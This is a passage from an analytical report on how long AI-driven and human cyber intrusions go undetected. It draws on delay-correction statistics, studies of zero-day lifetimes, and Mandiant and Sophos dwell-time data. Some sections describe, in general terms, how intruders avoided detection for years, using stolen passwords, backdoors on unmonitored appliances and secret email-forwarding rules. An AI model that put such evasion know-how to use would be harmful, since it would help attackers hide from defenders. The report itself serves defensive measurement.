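After one year, the recorded delays look almost the same whether the true mean delay is one year or five. An average recorded delay of three or four months in the first cases of AI-driven intrusion would therefore be weak evidence that defenders usually catch such intrusions within months. It would be much stronger evidence against a true mean of a few weeks than against one of several years.

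The longer a kind of attack has existed, the longer the delays that can appear in the records, so the average recorded delay rises. If the true mean delay is 12 months and attacks start at a constant rate, the recorded average is 3.4 months after one year, 5.7 after two and 7.3 after three. A reader could conclude that attackers were getting better at hiding, even though neither the attacks nor the defences had changed.

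The number of noticed cases is misleading in the same period. If the same number of operations begins each month and the mean delay is 12 months, people notice nearly eight times as many per month at the end of the first year as at the end of the first month. The rule that noticed cases grow at the same rate as all cases does not yet apply in this start-up phase, which *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* explicitly excludes.

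When an activity declines, the bias reverses. Most cases that come to light are then old ones with long delays. If the number of new operations has halved every two years for a long time, r is negative, and a true mean delay of 12 months appears as 18 months among the operations people are noticing now.

### One-time sweeps

Defenders sometimes find many operations at once. For example, a security firm might publish the traces left by a particular AI tool, leading thousands of companies to search their networks in the same week. A search that finds everything running at one moment over-represents long operations, because an operation that lasts 100 days is 100 times as likely to be running on the day of the search as one that lasts a day.

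The ten invented delays from the first section, which range from 2 to 700 days and average 100, show how strong this effect can be. Suppose operations with these delays begin at a steady rate, and each runs until someone notices it. On any given day, 70 percent of the running operations are ones that last 700 days, although only one in ten new operations lasts that long. Without the sweep, the operations it catches would have run for an average of 522 days from start to detection.

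The sweep cuts them short, on average halfway through, so the mean delay it records is 261 days:

mean delay recorded by a sweep = (mean of the squared delays)/(2 × mean delay).

That is still more than twice the true mean of 100 days and far above the median of 14 days. If delays are exponentially distributed, the sweep records the right average, because the operations it catches would have lasted twice the true mean on average, and it interrupts them halfway through on average. If the distribution has a long tail, the recorded average is too high.

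A search through complete old logs avoids this problem because it can find short operations that have already ended. How an operation was found therefore matters as much as its recorded delay, and there is no simple way to correct a list that mixes operations found by such searches with those discovered routinely.

### Correcting for late reports

Epidemiologists and insurers have long had to estimate recent cases from incomplete reports. Epidemiologists call this *nowcasting*. Insurers use the term *incurred but not reported* for claims from accidents they have not yet heard about. Both use older cases, whose reports have had time to arrive, to estimate how many recent ones are missing.

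The table shows invented counts at the end of a year. Each row covers the operations that began in one quarter, and question marks stand for discoveries that have not happened yet.

| Quarter begun | Noticed in same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Noticed so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 48 | 36 | 24 | ? | 108 | 120 |
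| Third | 60 | 45 | ? | ? | 105 | 150 |
| Fourth | 80 | ? | ? | ? | 80 | 200 |

Insurers call such a table a run-off triangle and fill it in with the *chain ladder* method. In the first three rows, people noticed 148 operations in the quarter the operations began and 259 by the end of the next quarter, 1.75 times as many. The same comparison gives 1.286 for the following quarter and 1.111 for the last. The estimate for the fourth row is therefore 80 × 1.75 × 1.286 × 1.111, or 200.

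The number of noticed operations falls in the second half of the year, but the estimated total rises throughout. Of about 570 operations, 177 are still unnoticed. The mean delay is 0.58 quarters among noticed operations and one quarter after correcting for the unnoticed ones.

This kind of correction can be accurate when the delays are well known. In simulated Ebola outbreaks, Britton and Scalia Tomba found that when doctors had reported 4,500 cases, about 1,900 more people were infected but not yet reported. The reported share of infections was between 68 and 72 percent in 95 percent of the simulations, close to what the theory predicted.

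### Corrected counts of cyber incidents

Two groups of researchers have applied such corrections to cyber incidents, and in both cases an apparent decline became a rise. In *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, Sangari and Dallal (2022) used a private collection of US incidents combined from several databases. They measured the time from each incident to its public report, which can be years. Marriott's 2014 breach became public in 2018. They then divided each month's count by the share of that month's incidents they expected to have become public so far. The raw counts fell after 2016, but the corrected counts rose.

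The method was tested by predicting how many incidents would be public a year later. The predictions made at the end of 2017 were too low for recent months. Those made at the end of 2018 were generally too high, except for the most recent months. The direction of the trend is therefore more believable than the exact totals.

In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) used more consistent data on breaches from 2012 to 2021, which companies had reported to the attorneys general of eight US states under mandatory notification laws. Raw counts fell after 2020, but the corrected counts were higher than before 2020 in every state. Companies reported at least 80 percent of breaches within a year, counting only breaches that they have reported or that the model expects them to report.

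The chain ladder assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same, but for data breaches it changed. Avanzi and colleagues found that the share of breaches reported in the quarter they occurred fell from over 30 percent in 2017 to under 15 percent in 2021. They advise against using the basic chain ladder for data breaches, and their own model lets the pattern change over time. In the invented table, 80 of the fourth quarter's operations were noticed in that quarter. If the share noticed that quickly had dropped from 40 to 20 percent, those 80 would imply a total of 400 instead of 200.

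The researchers could not tell how much of the growth in delays came from slower detection and how much from slower reporting, because only Maine published the dates on which companies discovered breaches, and only for three years. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found that delays also vary by industry. Avanzi and colleagues found longer delays for larger breaches, but *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found no relationship between size and delay in 698 US breaches from 2011 and 2012. The 2019 paper measured the time until a breach entered a database, which can be long simply because someone added old cases later.

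### What the correction leaves out

These methods are hard to apply to AI-driven operations. A new detection tool at a large AI provider could shorten delays within weeks, and attackers who use AI to test their malware against security products could lengthen them. Rapid growth in the number of operations is a problem even if delays are stable, because the method that Charniga and colleagues recommend for truncated data estimated the mean delay poorly in simulations that combined very rapid growth with long delays.

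Recorded delays also cannot be longer than the time since the misuse began. The longest delay in the invented table is three quarters, so the chain ladder treats the first row as complete. If another 50 operations from that quarter come to light two years later, all the estimates will have been too low. To address this, Sangari and Dallal fitted a curve that extends beyond the longest recorded delay and penalised delays of more than ten years, but the shape of that tail is largely an assumption. If autonomous AI misuse became practical in mid-2025, no recorded delay could exceed about 18 months by December 2026. Evidence about longer delays has to come from older kinds of secret activity.

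Operations that nobody ever notices do not affect the calculation. If they make up half of all operations, the true total in the example is 1,140 instead of 570, but every number in the table stays the same. The formula m/(1 + rm) also stays the same, because it describes only operations that someone eventually notices.

Unreported cases can far outnumber reported ones. Avanzi and colleagues cite Australia, where data breach notifications rose 712 percent in the first year of mandatory reporting from the previous year, when reporting was voluntary. Correcting the voluntary reports for delay would not have revealed breaches that companies had decided not to report.

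## How long secret software flaws stay secret

AI-driven attacks are too recent to provide records of long delays before detection, but people were already keeping software flaws secret decades ago. Researchers have used several methods to measure how long these flaws stay secret, and the results range from months to years.

### RAND's private collection of exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, covers 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private research group that appears in the study under the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The study leaves out another 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent, because they were too sensitive.

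A flaw's lifetime ran from when BUSBY found it and judged it worth exploiting until an outsider made it public. To find these dates, three analysts spent a week reading BUSBY's code and documents, then searched public databases and mailing lists for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They could rarely test whether an exploit still worked on the latest version of the software. A flaw that a foreign government had also found and kept to itself still counted as secret.

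| Status in March 2016 | Number of exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret | 66 |
| An outsider had made the flaw public | 75 |
| BUSBY had made the flaw public | 8 |
| Programmers had removed the flaw without recognising it | 21 |
| Still secret, in a product that nobody maintains | 13 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

The survival estimates use 127 of these exploits, all with known discovery dates. Outsiders had disclosed 63 of them, and the other 64 were still secret. Those 64 are censored observations because their lifetimes had not ended.

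Ablon and Bogart first drew a Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of flaws still secret at each age. By this estimate, a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 and three quarters within 9.53. The 95 percent confidence interval for the median is 3.71 to 7.55 years.

This curve doesn't give a mean lifetime because it stops before reaching zero, since many flaws were still secret. Ablon and Bogart therefore fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that the chance of disclosure stays constant over time, and extended it. This gave a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent interval from 5.39 to 8.84 years. The estimated mean of an exponential curve is the total time observed divided by the number of disclosures, so 63 disclosures and a mean of 6.9 years imply about 435 years of observation across all the flaws.

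The quartiles provide a check on the exponential curve.

| Share of flaws made public | Kaplan-Meier estimate | Exponential curve with a mean of 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.51 years | 1.99 years |
| 50% | 5.07 years | 4.78 years |
| 75% | 9.53 years | 9.57 years |

The fit is good except at the start, where flaws became public faster than the exponential curve predicts. The quartiles imply a yearly chance of disclosure of about 17 percent up to the first quartile, 11 percent from there to the median, and 14 percent from the median to the third quartile. Flaws that had stayed secret for five years were not noticeably less likely to be disclosed afterwards, so there is no sign of a long tail in this range, though BUSBY had held few flaws for that long. The median is a safer figure than the 6.9-year mean, because nearly a quarter of the mean comes from the part of the exponential curve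 beyond ten years, where there was little or no data to check it against.

Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret. Linux flaws stayed secret for an estimated mean of 8.6 years and Windows flaws for 6.4, but so few were disclosed that the difference could be due to chance. Of nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from others, seven became public, after an average of slightly less than a year and a half. The survival estimates exclude these exploits because their discovery dates were unknown.

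Building an exploit took little time compared with these lifetimes. The median time from finding a flaw to having a reliable exploit was 22 days, and 71 percent of exploits took 31 days or less, although one took 955. These figures exclude the time spent searching for the flaw, which researchers said is usually longer.

Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code. Independent rediscovery of the flaw was a less common cause. None of the developers believed that a customer had revealed a flaw by using it, but they rarely know what their customers do with an exploit. One group estimated that half of its exploits were never sold.

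### Why 5.7 percent a year does not mean a 17-year lifetime

The study also found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of the zero-days in a stockpile each year. If every flaw had that chance of disclosure each year, the mean lifetime would be about 17 years. If lifetimes instead followed an exponential curve with a mean of 6.9 years, 13.5 percent of flaws would become public each year.

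The figures disagree because they measure different things. Ablon explains the yearly rate in conference slides with the same title as the study. An organisation collects flaws for 365 days, then checks what share of its stockpile outsiders have disclosed. It discards the disclosed flaws, keeps the rest and starts again. The rate is the median of these shares.

This procedure gives a lower number partly because flaws added during the year have had less than a full year to become public by the December check. If 13.5 percent of flaws become public in their first year, only about 7 percent of those added evenly through a calendar year will be public by the end of it. The stockpile also includes flaws that programmers removed by accident and flaws of uncertain status, both of which the lifetime estimate leaves out.

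Taking the median also reduces the influence of bad years. If the yearly shares were 0, 3, 6, 12 and 19 percent, the median would be 6 percent and the mean 8 percent. BUSBY's yearly shares varied about this much, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on how often the organisation checks its stockpile. With checks every 90 days, the median share of flaws that became public between checks is 0.87 percent, which compounds to only 3.4 percent over a year. With checks every 30 days, the median is zero, because in most months no flaws became public. With a single check after 14 years, the share is 40 percent. The owner of a stockpile can use the yearly rate to estimate what a typical annual check will find, but not to predict how long a flaw will stay secret.

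### How often two people report the same flaw

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured rediscovery using only serious flaws reported to software makers. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
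| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most second reports came quickly. For Android, 13.9 percent of flaws had a second report within a month and 20.2 percent within three months. For Chrome, the figures were 6.9 and 9.5 percent.

These rates leave out some rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. For open-source projects such as OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the window for reporting a rediscovery can be as short as a week. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

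The table comes from a revised version of the paper. In the original, published in July 2017, Herr and colleagues studied more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were rediscovered within a year. The security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) examined their data and objected that many of the Chrome duplicates came from fuzzers, programs that feed software junk input until it crashes. Often the same fuzzer had hit the same flaw again. The blog also traced almost all the Android duplicates it checked to one media library and said fuzzers had found those flaws too.

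Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, accepted the criticism of the Chrome data. They had relied on labels in Google's database that marked automatic reports and repeat reports from one person as duplicates. They also withdrew the original paper's claim about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use.

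The revised paper still counts flaws that both Google's fuzzer and an outsider found, because attackers can run fuzzers too. That is reasonable for measuring how often people find the same easy flaws, but less useful for studying flaws that a skilled group has chosen to keep secret.

Herr told CyberScoop that the RAND study addressed a different question, how long zero-days stay secret. Even so, the two studies' first-year estimates are closer than their best-known figures suggest. On RAND's exponential curve, 13.5 percent of flaws become public within a year, which is between the Chrome and Android rates. The gap is larger at 90 days, when the curve gives 3.5 percent.

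Selection probably explains much of that gap. The data of Herr and colleagues consist of flaws that someone had just found and reported, often while others were examining the same code. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws they could use, sometimes with different methods. There is very little evidence from an actual intelligence agency. Herr and colleagues note that others had already found one of five serious flaws in a 2017 leak of NSA tools. That is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 72 percent.

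### Counting from the release of the software

A flaw can exist for years before anyone finds it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla measured the time from the release of the first affected version to the flaw's public disclosure, using 1,391 flaws from a May 2003 copy of a public database. An exponential curve fitted to these times has a mean of 48.6 months, or about four years. That corresponds to a half-life of 2.8 years, although the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.

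The four-year estimate is probably too short because the database contained only flaws that had already been disclosed, leaving out those that stayed secret longer (right truncation). To reduce this bias, Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries over time. The data were therefore compatible with people finding flaws at a constant rate, without noticeably reducing the number left to find.

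If the supply of flaws is that large, someone else is very unlikely to find any particular one. Rescorla doubted this extreme version because rediscoveries do happen. He thought it more likely that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while many others are almost never found. That would produce a long tail, which BUSBY's data may not have shown because the group only began collecting in 2002.

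A flaw could become public sooner once attackers start using it. Rescorla cites an estimate that such flaws become public after about a month, but says there was no good data.

### Searching old records for attacks

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found a way to measure how long software flaws stay secret, using records from the security company Symantec. The records covered 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data, and listed the programs each computer had downloaded since February 2008, including ones not yet known to be harmful.

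The search worked backwards from flaws that were already public:

1. List publicly known flaws and the malware known to exploit them.
2. Look up the digital fingerprints of the malware files in Symantec's antivirus records.
3. Search the download history for the first appearance of each file.
4. If a file appeared before its flaw became public, count a zero-day attack.

"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of real-world attacks, identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For 11 of them, nobody had known about these early attacks, even though some of the flaws had been public since 2008. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before the flaws became public, with a median of 8 months and a mean of about 10 months (312 days).

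Bilge and Dumitras later cautioned in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) that these durations are lower bounds, since an attack may have begun before the records did. Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days over the same four years, and the automated search missed about eight of them a year. It could not detect attacks through web pages or documents that left no matching program file, and it had trouble with malware that changes its form. Most of the attacks it found were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

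| Study | Start of the period measured | End of the period measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group finds the flaw | An outsider makes it public | Median 5.1 years, mean 6.9 |
| Herr and colleagues | Someone reports the flaw to its maker | Someone else reports it, before a fix is public | 12.7% reported twice |
| Rescorla | The flawed software is released | The flaw becomes public | Mean about 4 years, probably too short |
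| Bilge and Dumitras | A file exploiting the flaw reaches a computer in the records | The flaw becomes public | Median 8 months, mean 312 days |

The flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied stayed secret for much less time after their first recorded use than BUSBY's flaws did after discovery. Using a flaw may well expose it sooner, but the difference in the figures exaggerates this effect. Bilge and Dumitras's records covered less than four years, so they could not show a seven-year attack, and the search could not find attacks on flaws that were still secret.

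### What carries over to AI misuse

A software flaw can stay secret for seven years, but this doesn't show that an AI operation could, because the two differ in several relevant ways.

An unused exploit in a private collection leaves no trace on anyone's computer, so others can discover the flaw only by examining the same code. An AI misuse operation, by contrast, has to take actions such as logging in, copying files or sending requests to an AI provider, and each one gives someone a chance to notice it.

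Anyone with a copy of a program can look for flaws in it, and thousands of people do so for money. But evidence of an AI misuse operation is usually available only to the victim, the AI provider and perhaps a security firm. This could make an operation harder to find than a flaw in popular software, particularly if the victim has no security staff and the attacker runs a downloaded model.

The end points also differ. RAND's lifetimes end at public disclosure, which usually comes later than the first notice that ends a detection delay.

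Flaw lifetimes are an especially poor guide to extortion, which criminals have to reveal to their victims.

Programmers removed 21 of BUSBY's 207 flaws, about 10 percent, without realising that they were there. Similarly, a company might replace a hacked server for unrelated reasons and destroy the only evidence of the break-in, so the operation would never be noticed. The 10 percent figure does not apply to AI misuse, because it depends on how often programmers rewrite code.

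The RAND lifetimes show that skilled people can keep a technical secret for many years when keeping it requires no activity. They are best treated as an upper extreme for operations that someone eventually notices, not as an estimate of how long an active operation would last. They set no limit on how long an operation could run if its evidence has disappeared.

Bilge and Dumitras's method applies better to AI misuse because it starts from harmful activity. Once investigators know what traces a particular AI tool leaves, they can search old records for earlier cases. These traces might be a distinctive sequence of commands, a server address or the attacker's instructions to a model. AI providers could search their own stored logs too.

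Such a search needs records that someone collected before knowing what they would be useful for. If the logs had gone back only 90 days, more than half of the attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found would have seemed to start on the earliest date in the logs. The search also needs something that stays the same from one attack to the next. Symantec could match identical files, but an AI agent can write new code for each victim. Investigators may therefore have to look for patterns of behaviour, which produces more false alarms.

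### AI and zero-days in 2025 and 2026

All these studies cover a time when people did most of the searching for flaws, with help from tools such as fuzzers. AI systems now find flaws that human reviewers missed for decades. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That age is counted from when the flaw was introduced, as in Rescorla's data, and does not mean that anyone had secretly known about it all that time.

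If defenders use AI to find and fix old flaws, collections of secret flaws should lose their value faster. On RAND's exponential curve, tripling the rate at which outsiders disclose flaws would cut the mean lifetime from 6.9 to 2.3 years and raise the share that become public within a year from 13.5 to 35 percent.

Attackers can use AI to replace the secret flaws they lose. The group tracked by Anthropic used a workflow that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. That is a much faster pace than BUSBY's, which found 29 in 2010, its best year in the RAND data. The comparison is rough, because most of BUSBY's 29 were working exploits, while many of the newer group's candidates may have been useless.

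In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit it judged to have been built with AI. Attackers may have built others earlier, since finished code doesn't necessarily show how it was written. Bilge and Dumitras found 11 attacks that nobody had recognised before, which is a reason to expect that investigators will find earlier AI-built exploits.

Otto reported that Google's count of exploited zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to about 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. If zero-days came to light independently at a steady 11 a month, only about one month in 400 would have 22 or more. But the discoveries are not fully independent, because uncovering a single operation can add several zero-days to the count. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used four.

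Even if the rise is not due to chance, it could have different causes. Suppose attackers were using 40 zero-days a month in 2025 and defenders noticed a fifth of them, which gives 8. All of the following would produce a count of about 22:

| Zero-days attackers use in a month | Share that defenders notice | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20% | 22 |
| 40 | 55% | 22 |
| 73 | 30% | 22 |

In the first case attacks have nearly tripled, in the second only detection has improved, and in the third attacks have increased and detection has improved. AI could contribute to any of them, because attackers and defenders both use it. Attackers may also be using their stockpiled zero-days sooner, for fear that someone else's AI will find the same flaws. That would raise the number of attacks for a while even if nobody was finding zero-days any faster.

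Knowing when attackers first used each flaw would help distinguish these explanations. If defenders have become better at finding long-running attacks, many of the newly counted zero-days should have been in use for months or years. If the number of attacks has jumped, most should have been in use only briefly. Monthly totals do not include dates of first use, but a search of old records like the one by Bilge and Dumitras could find them.

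## How long intruders stay in networks before they are found

Network intrusions are usually found much sooner than secret software flaws. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that half of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 had gone undetected for two weeks or less, and at least one for five years or more.

### What dwell time measures

Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations that hire it and publishes statistics on these cases every year. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025.

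Mandiant counts dwell time, the days an intruder is present before detection, from what SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* calls the "assumed initial intrusion". In practice, this is the earliest sign of the intruder that investigators can find. Older signs have often disappeared, so the recorded dwell time is often too short. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. The security firm Sophos' yearly study, *Nowhere, man* (2026), found that missing logs were the second most common problem of this kind in its cases. Some firewalls kept logs for seven days by default, and others for 24 hours.

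Dwell time can also be much shorter than the detection delay. An intruder who copies a database in an afternoon and never returns is present for one day, even if the victim finds out a year later.

Right truncation also affects the figures, because they cover only intrusions that someone noticed and asked the firm to investigate.

### Mandiant's figures for 2025

Intruders stayed in networks for a median of 14 days before they were found, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government.

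The table shows how widely the cases varied. It separates out ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so attackers can demand payment to unlock them.

| Dwell time | All cases | Ransomware | All other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
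| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |

The mean dwell time, which determines how many intruders are unnoticed at a given moment, is much higher than the median. If every case had the shortest dwell time in its band, the mean would be about 45 days, more than three times the median. If every case were in the middle of its band, and the longest ones lasted exactly five years, the mean would be about 116 days. That is probably too high, because most cases in the one-to-five-year band likely lasted closer to one year. In both calculations, the 6 percent of cases that lasted more than a year account for over half of the mean.

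Mandiant attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, but it could also be due to chance. The smallest share in the "all cases" column is 0.2 percent, which would be one case in a sample of about 500. The share of intrusions found within a week fell from 45.1 percent in 2024 to 41.5 percent in 2025, which could easily happen by chance in samples of that size. The median rose even though the share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4 to 11.6 percent.

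### How intrusions come to light

In 2011 victims discovered only 6 percent of the intrusions in Mandiant's data themselves. By 2025 they discovered about half.

| Who noticed or announced it first | All cases | Ransomware | All other cases | Median dwell time, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% | 53% | 9 days |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% | 37% | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% | 10% | 7 days |

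The outside organisations include police forces, national cybersecurity agencies and security companies. They often have evidence that the victim lacks, such as a list of victims on a criminal's server.

In ransomware cases, the median dwell time was five days when the attacker announced the intrusion and 12 days when the victim discovered it. The sample appears to be small, either 27 or 54 cases, because the ransomware percentages in the dwell-time table are all multiples of 1/27.

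Extortionists choose when to reveal themselves. In August 2025 attackers broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's business software, and in September they sent extortion emails. In another campaign that year, one group tricked employees over the phone into giving it access to company data, and the victims later received demands in the name of ShinyHunters. So much time passed between the theft and the demands that Google's analysts track the two under separate names.

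### Why the median fell

Mandiant reports that the median time intruders spent in a network before they were found fell from 416 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015, 56 in 2019 and 14 in 2025. Part of this fall could be due to an increase in ransomware, which adds many short cases to the data and lowers the median even if quiet intruders are found no sooner.

In the following invented example, there are 90 quiet intrusions every year, and defenders take as long to find them in the later year as in the first. Only the number of ransomware attacks changes.

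| Type of intrusion and time until detection | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, 5 days | 10 | 60 |
| Quiet, 10 days | 18 | 18 |
| Quiet, 50 days | 18 | 18 |
| Quiet, 120 days | 18 | 18 |
| Quiet, 250 days | 18 | 18 |
| Quiet, 600 days | 18 | 18 |
| **Median, all intrusions** | **120 days** | **10 days** |
| **Mean, all intrusions** | **186 days** | **126 days** |
| **Unnoticed at any moment** | **about 51** | **about 52** |

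The median falls by more than 90 percent, yet the number of unnoticed intruders rises slightly. The median for quiet intrusions alone is 120 days in both years.

In Mandiant's data, the median time before intruders were found fell from 56 to 24 days in 2020. Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* reports that ransomware rose from 14 to 25 percent of Mandiant's investigations that year. In 2023 the median fell again, from 16 to 10 days, while ransomware rose from 18 to 23 percent, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

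We estimate that the growth of ransomware explains at most about two thirds of the rise in the share of intrusions found within 30 days, from 40.7 percent in 2019 to 52.5 percent in 2020. If every ransomware case in 2019 was found within 30 days, then so were 31 percent of the other intrusions. With the same 31 percent but a ransomware share of 25 percent, the total for 2020 would have been 48.3 percent.

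Ransomware explains much less of the fall over the whole decade. In 2025 it was back down to 13 percent of cases, close to its 2019 share, but the median was 14 days, compared with 56 in 2019. Leaving ransomware out of the 2025 data would raise the median only to between two and three weeks, still far below the 146 days of 2015.

Other figures also point to a broader change. Among intrusions that victims discovered themselves, the median time to discovery fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025. Victims discovered a similar share of intrusions in both years, 47 and 52 percent. The share of all intrusions that lasted more than a year fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 6 percent in 2025, or 7 percent if ransomware is excluded.

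Defenders have probably become faster, but the mix of cases can also change in ways unrelated to ransomware. Mandiant may now see more criminals who steal data quickly and demand payment without encrypting anything, or more clients with good monitoring. Growth in the number of attacks would also shorten recorded dwell times. The published figures do not separate these causes.

### Smaller companies and monitored networks

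Sophos reports a median dwell time of only three days. Its study covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 percent of which came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. In 69 percent of cases, the victim was already paying Sophos to monitor its network, and in the rest, the victim called in Sophos's incident-response teams.

| Group of cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
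| Sophos, monitored customers | 2 days |
| Sophos, all cases | 3 days |
| Sophos, incident response | 5 days |
| Sophos, incident response without ransomware | 6 days |
| Mandiant, ransomware | 9 days |
| Mandiant, all cases | 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days |

The definitions are similar. Sophos measures dwell time from the start of an attack to its detection, according to a 2025 press release reprinted on The Iskandarian. The large differences probably come from who the customers are and who attacks them. Monitored customers have someone watching for intruders all the time, and small manufacturers and builders are less likely than defence companies to attract spies.

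Sophos' incident-response cases are the most comparable with Mandiant's, because in both, investigators normally arrive after something has gone wrong. Their median times to detection still differ by a factor of almost three.

A change in the mix of cases has already affected Sophos' overall median, which fell from four days to two in the previous edition. SecurityBrief UK reported that the decrease came from including monitored customers in the data, so it does not show that defenders became twice as fast in a year.

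### Intrusions that lasted for years

In September 2023 a group that Google links to China broke into a server at a North American medical research institution. The server ran REDCap, a program that researchers use to build databases and surveys. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, describe how the intruders worked:

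1. Three months after breaking in, they installed malware that recorded users' passwords and copied itself into each new version of REDCap.
2. More than a year after breaking in, they used a stolen password to take over an administrator's account.
3. They added an email rule that secretly forwarded any message containing certain words, names or addresses to an account they controlled.

According to CyberScoop, the intrusion was discovered in November 2025, about 26 months after it began. Google notified the institution and found the same malware at several other organisations in the United States and Canada.

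The University of Nebraska Medical Center had an even longer intrusion in the same software. In February 2026 it learned that REDCap had a flaw that could let outsiders in, and it immediately took its copy offline. Its *Notice of REDCap data security incident* says investigators then found that someone had unauthorised access for 867 days, from 20 September 2023 to 3 February 2026. They could not determine whether the intruder had looked at any personal information.

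The two cases may or may not be part of the same campaign. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Important Security Update* notes that Google has not named the institutions the group broke into.

An earlier attack on the Nebraska centre took far less time to discover. From 27 August to 20 September 2020, an intruder used malware on a network the centre shared with a hospital group. The Associated Press (2021) reported that the organisation's own technology staff discovered the intrusion after 24 days, when they noticed unusual network activity. The same institution can therefore take weeks to find one intruder and years to find another, depending on where the intruder is and what they do.

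Mandiant investigated long intrusions by a suspected Chinese espionage group that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. In these cases, the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. The group installed the backdoor on network appliances that cannot run ordinary security software. It also copied virtual servers and took passwords from copies that were never switched on, so the security software on the originals raised no alarm. A suspected Iranian group stayed in some networks for more than two years, often after entering through a supplier.

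In these cases the intruders mostly used valid passwords and avoided closely monitored computers. They also did nothing that would force the victim to react. The intrusions at the research institution and in Nebraska were discovered after information came from outside: a warning from Google in one case and news of a software flaw in the other. Without that information, both might have lasted longer.

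### Which figures fit AI misuse

Almost all of this evidence concerns human intruders. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Sophos' responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video. The figures also measure only the time until someone notices an intruder, which may be well before anyone recognises that the intruder is an AI.

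Different kinds of AI misuse correspond to different parts of the data.

| Kind of AI misuse | Closest figures from human intrusions |
|---|---|
| Extortion | Median of 9 days for ransomware, or 5 when the attacker announces it |
| Quiet data theft | Median of roughly two to three weeks for all cases except ransomware |
| Long-term placement in a network | Median of 122 days for espionage, average of 393 days for BRICKSTORM |

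The ransomware figures are a reasonable guide to how long an AI agent might go unnoticed if it breaks in, locks files and demands money. None of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025 had lasted more than a year. The figures are less reliable for an agent that steals data from hundreds of companies before its operator contacts any of them, because the first victims may not receive a demand for months. A faster AI attack would shorten the time to discovery only if the operator also sent the demand sooner.

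Two to three weeks is probably too short an estimate for quiet data theft, because it comes from a broad group of cases that includes failed attacks and other crimes. Investigators at Sophos often see thieves enter a network, copy data and leave without identifying themselves or contacting the victim. The faster an AI agent can do this, the less time defenders have to detect it while it is in the network. Its dwell time might be an hour, but the theft could go unnoticed until the data turns up for sale, if it ever does.

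Espionage is the best comparison for an AI agent placed in a network to collect information or wait for instructions. North Korean IT workers are also relevant, because an agent with a valid account could look like an ordinary remote employee. The 122-day median for both groups is probably too low for such operations, since it leaves out intruders who have not been found. Even among the espionage cases Mandiant investigated, more than half had begun before the oldest entry in a 90-day log.

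## Estimating unseen cases from overlapping reports

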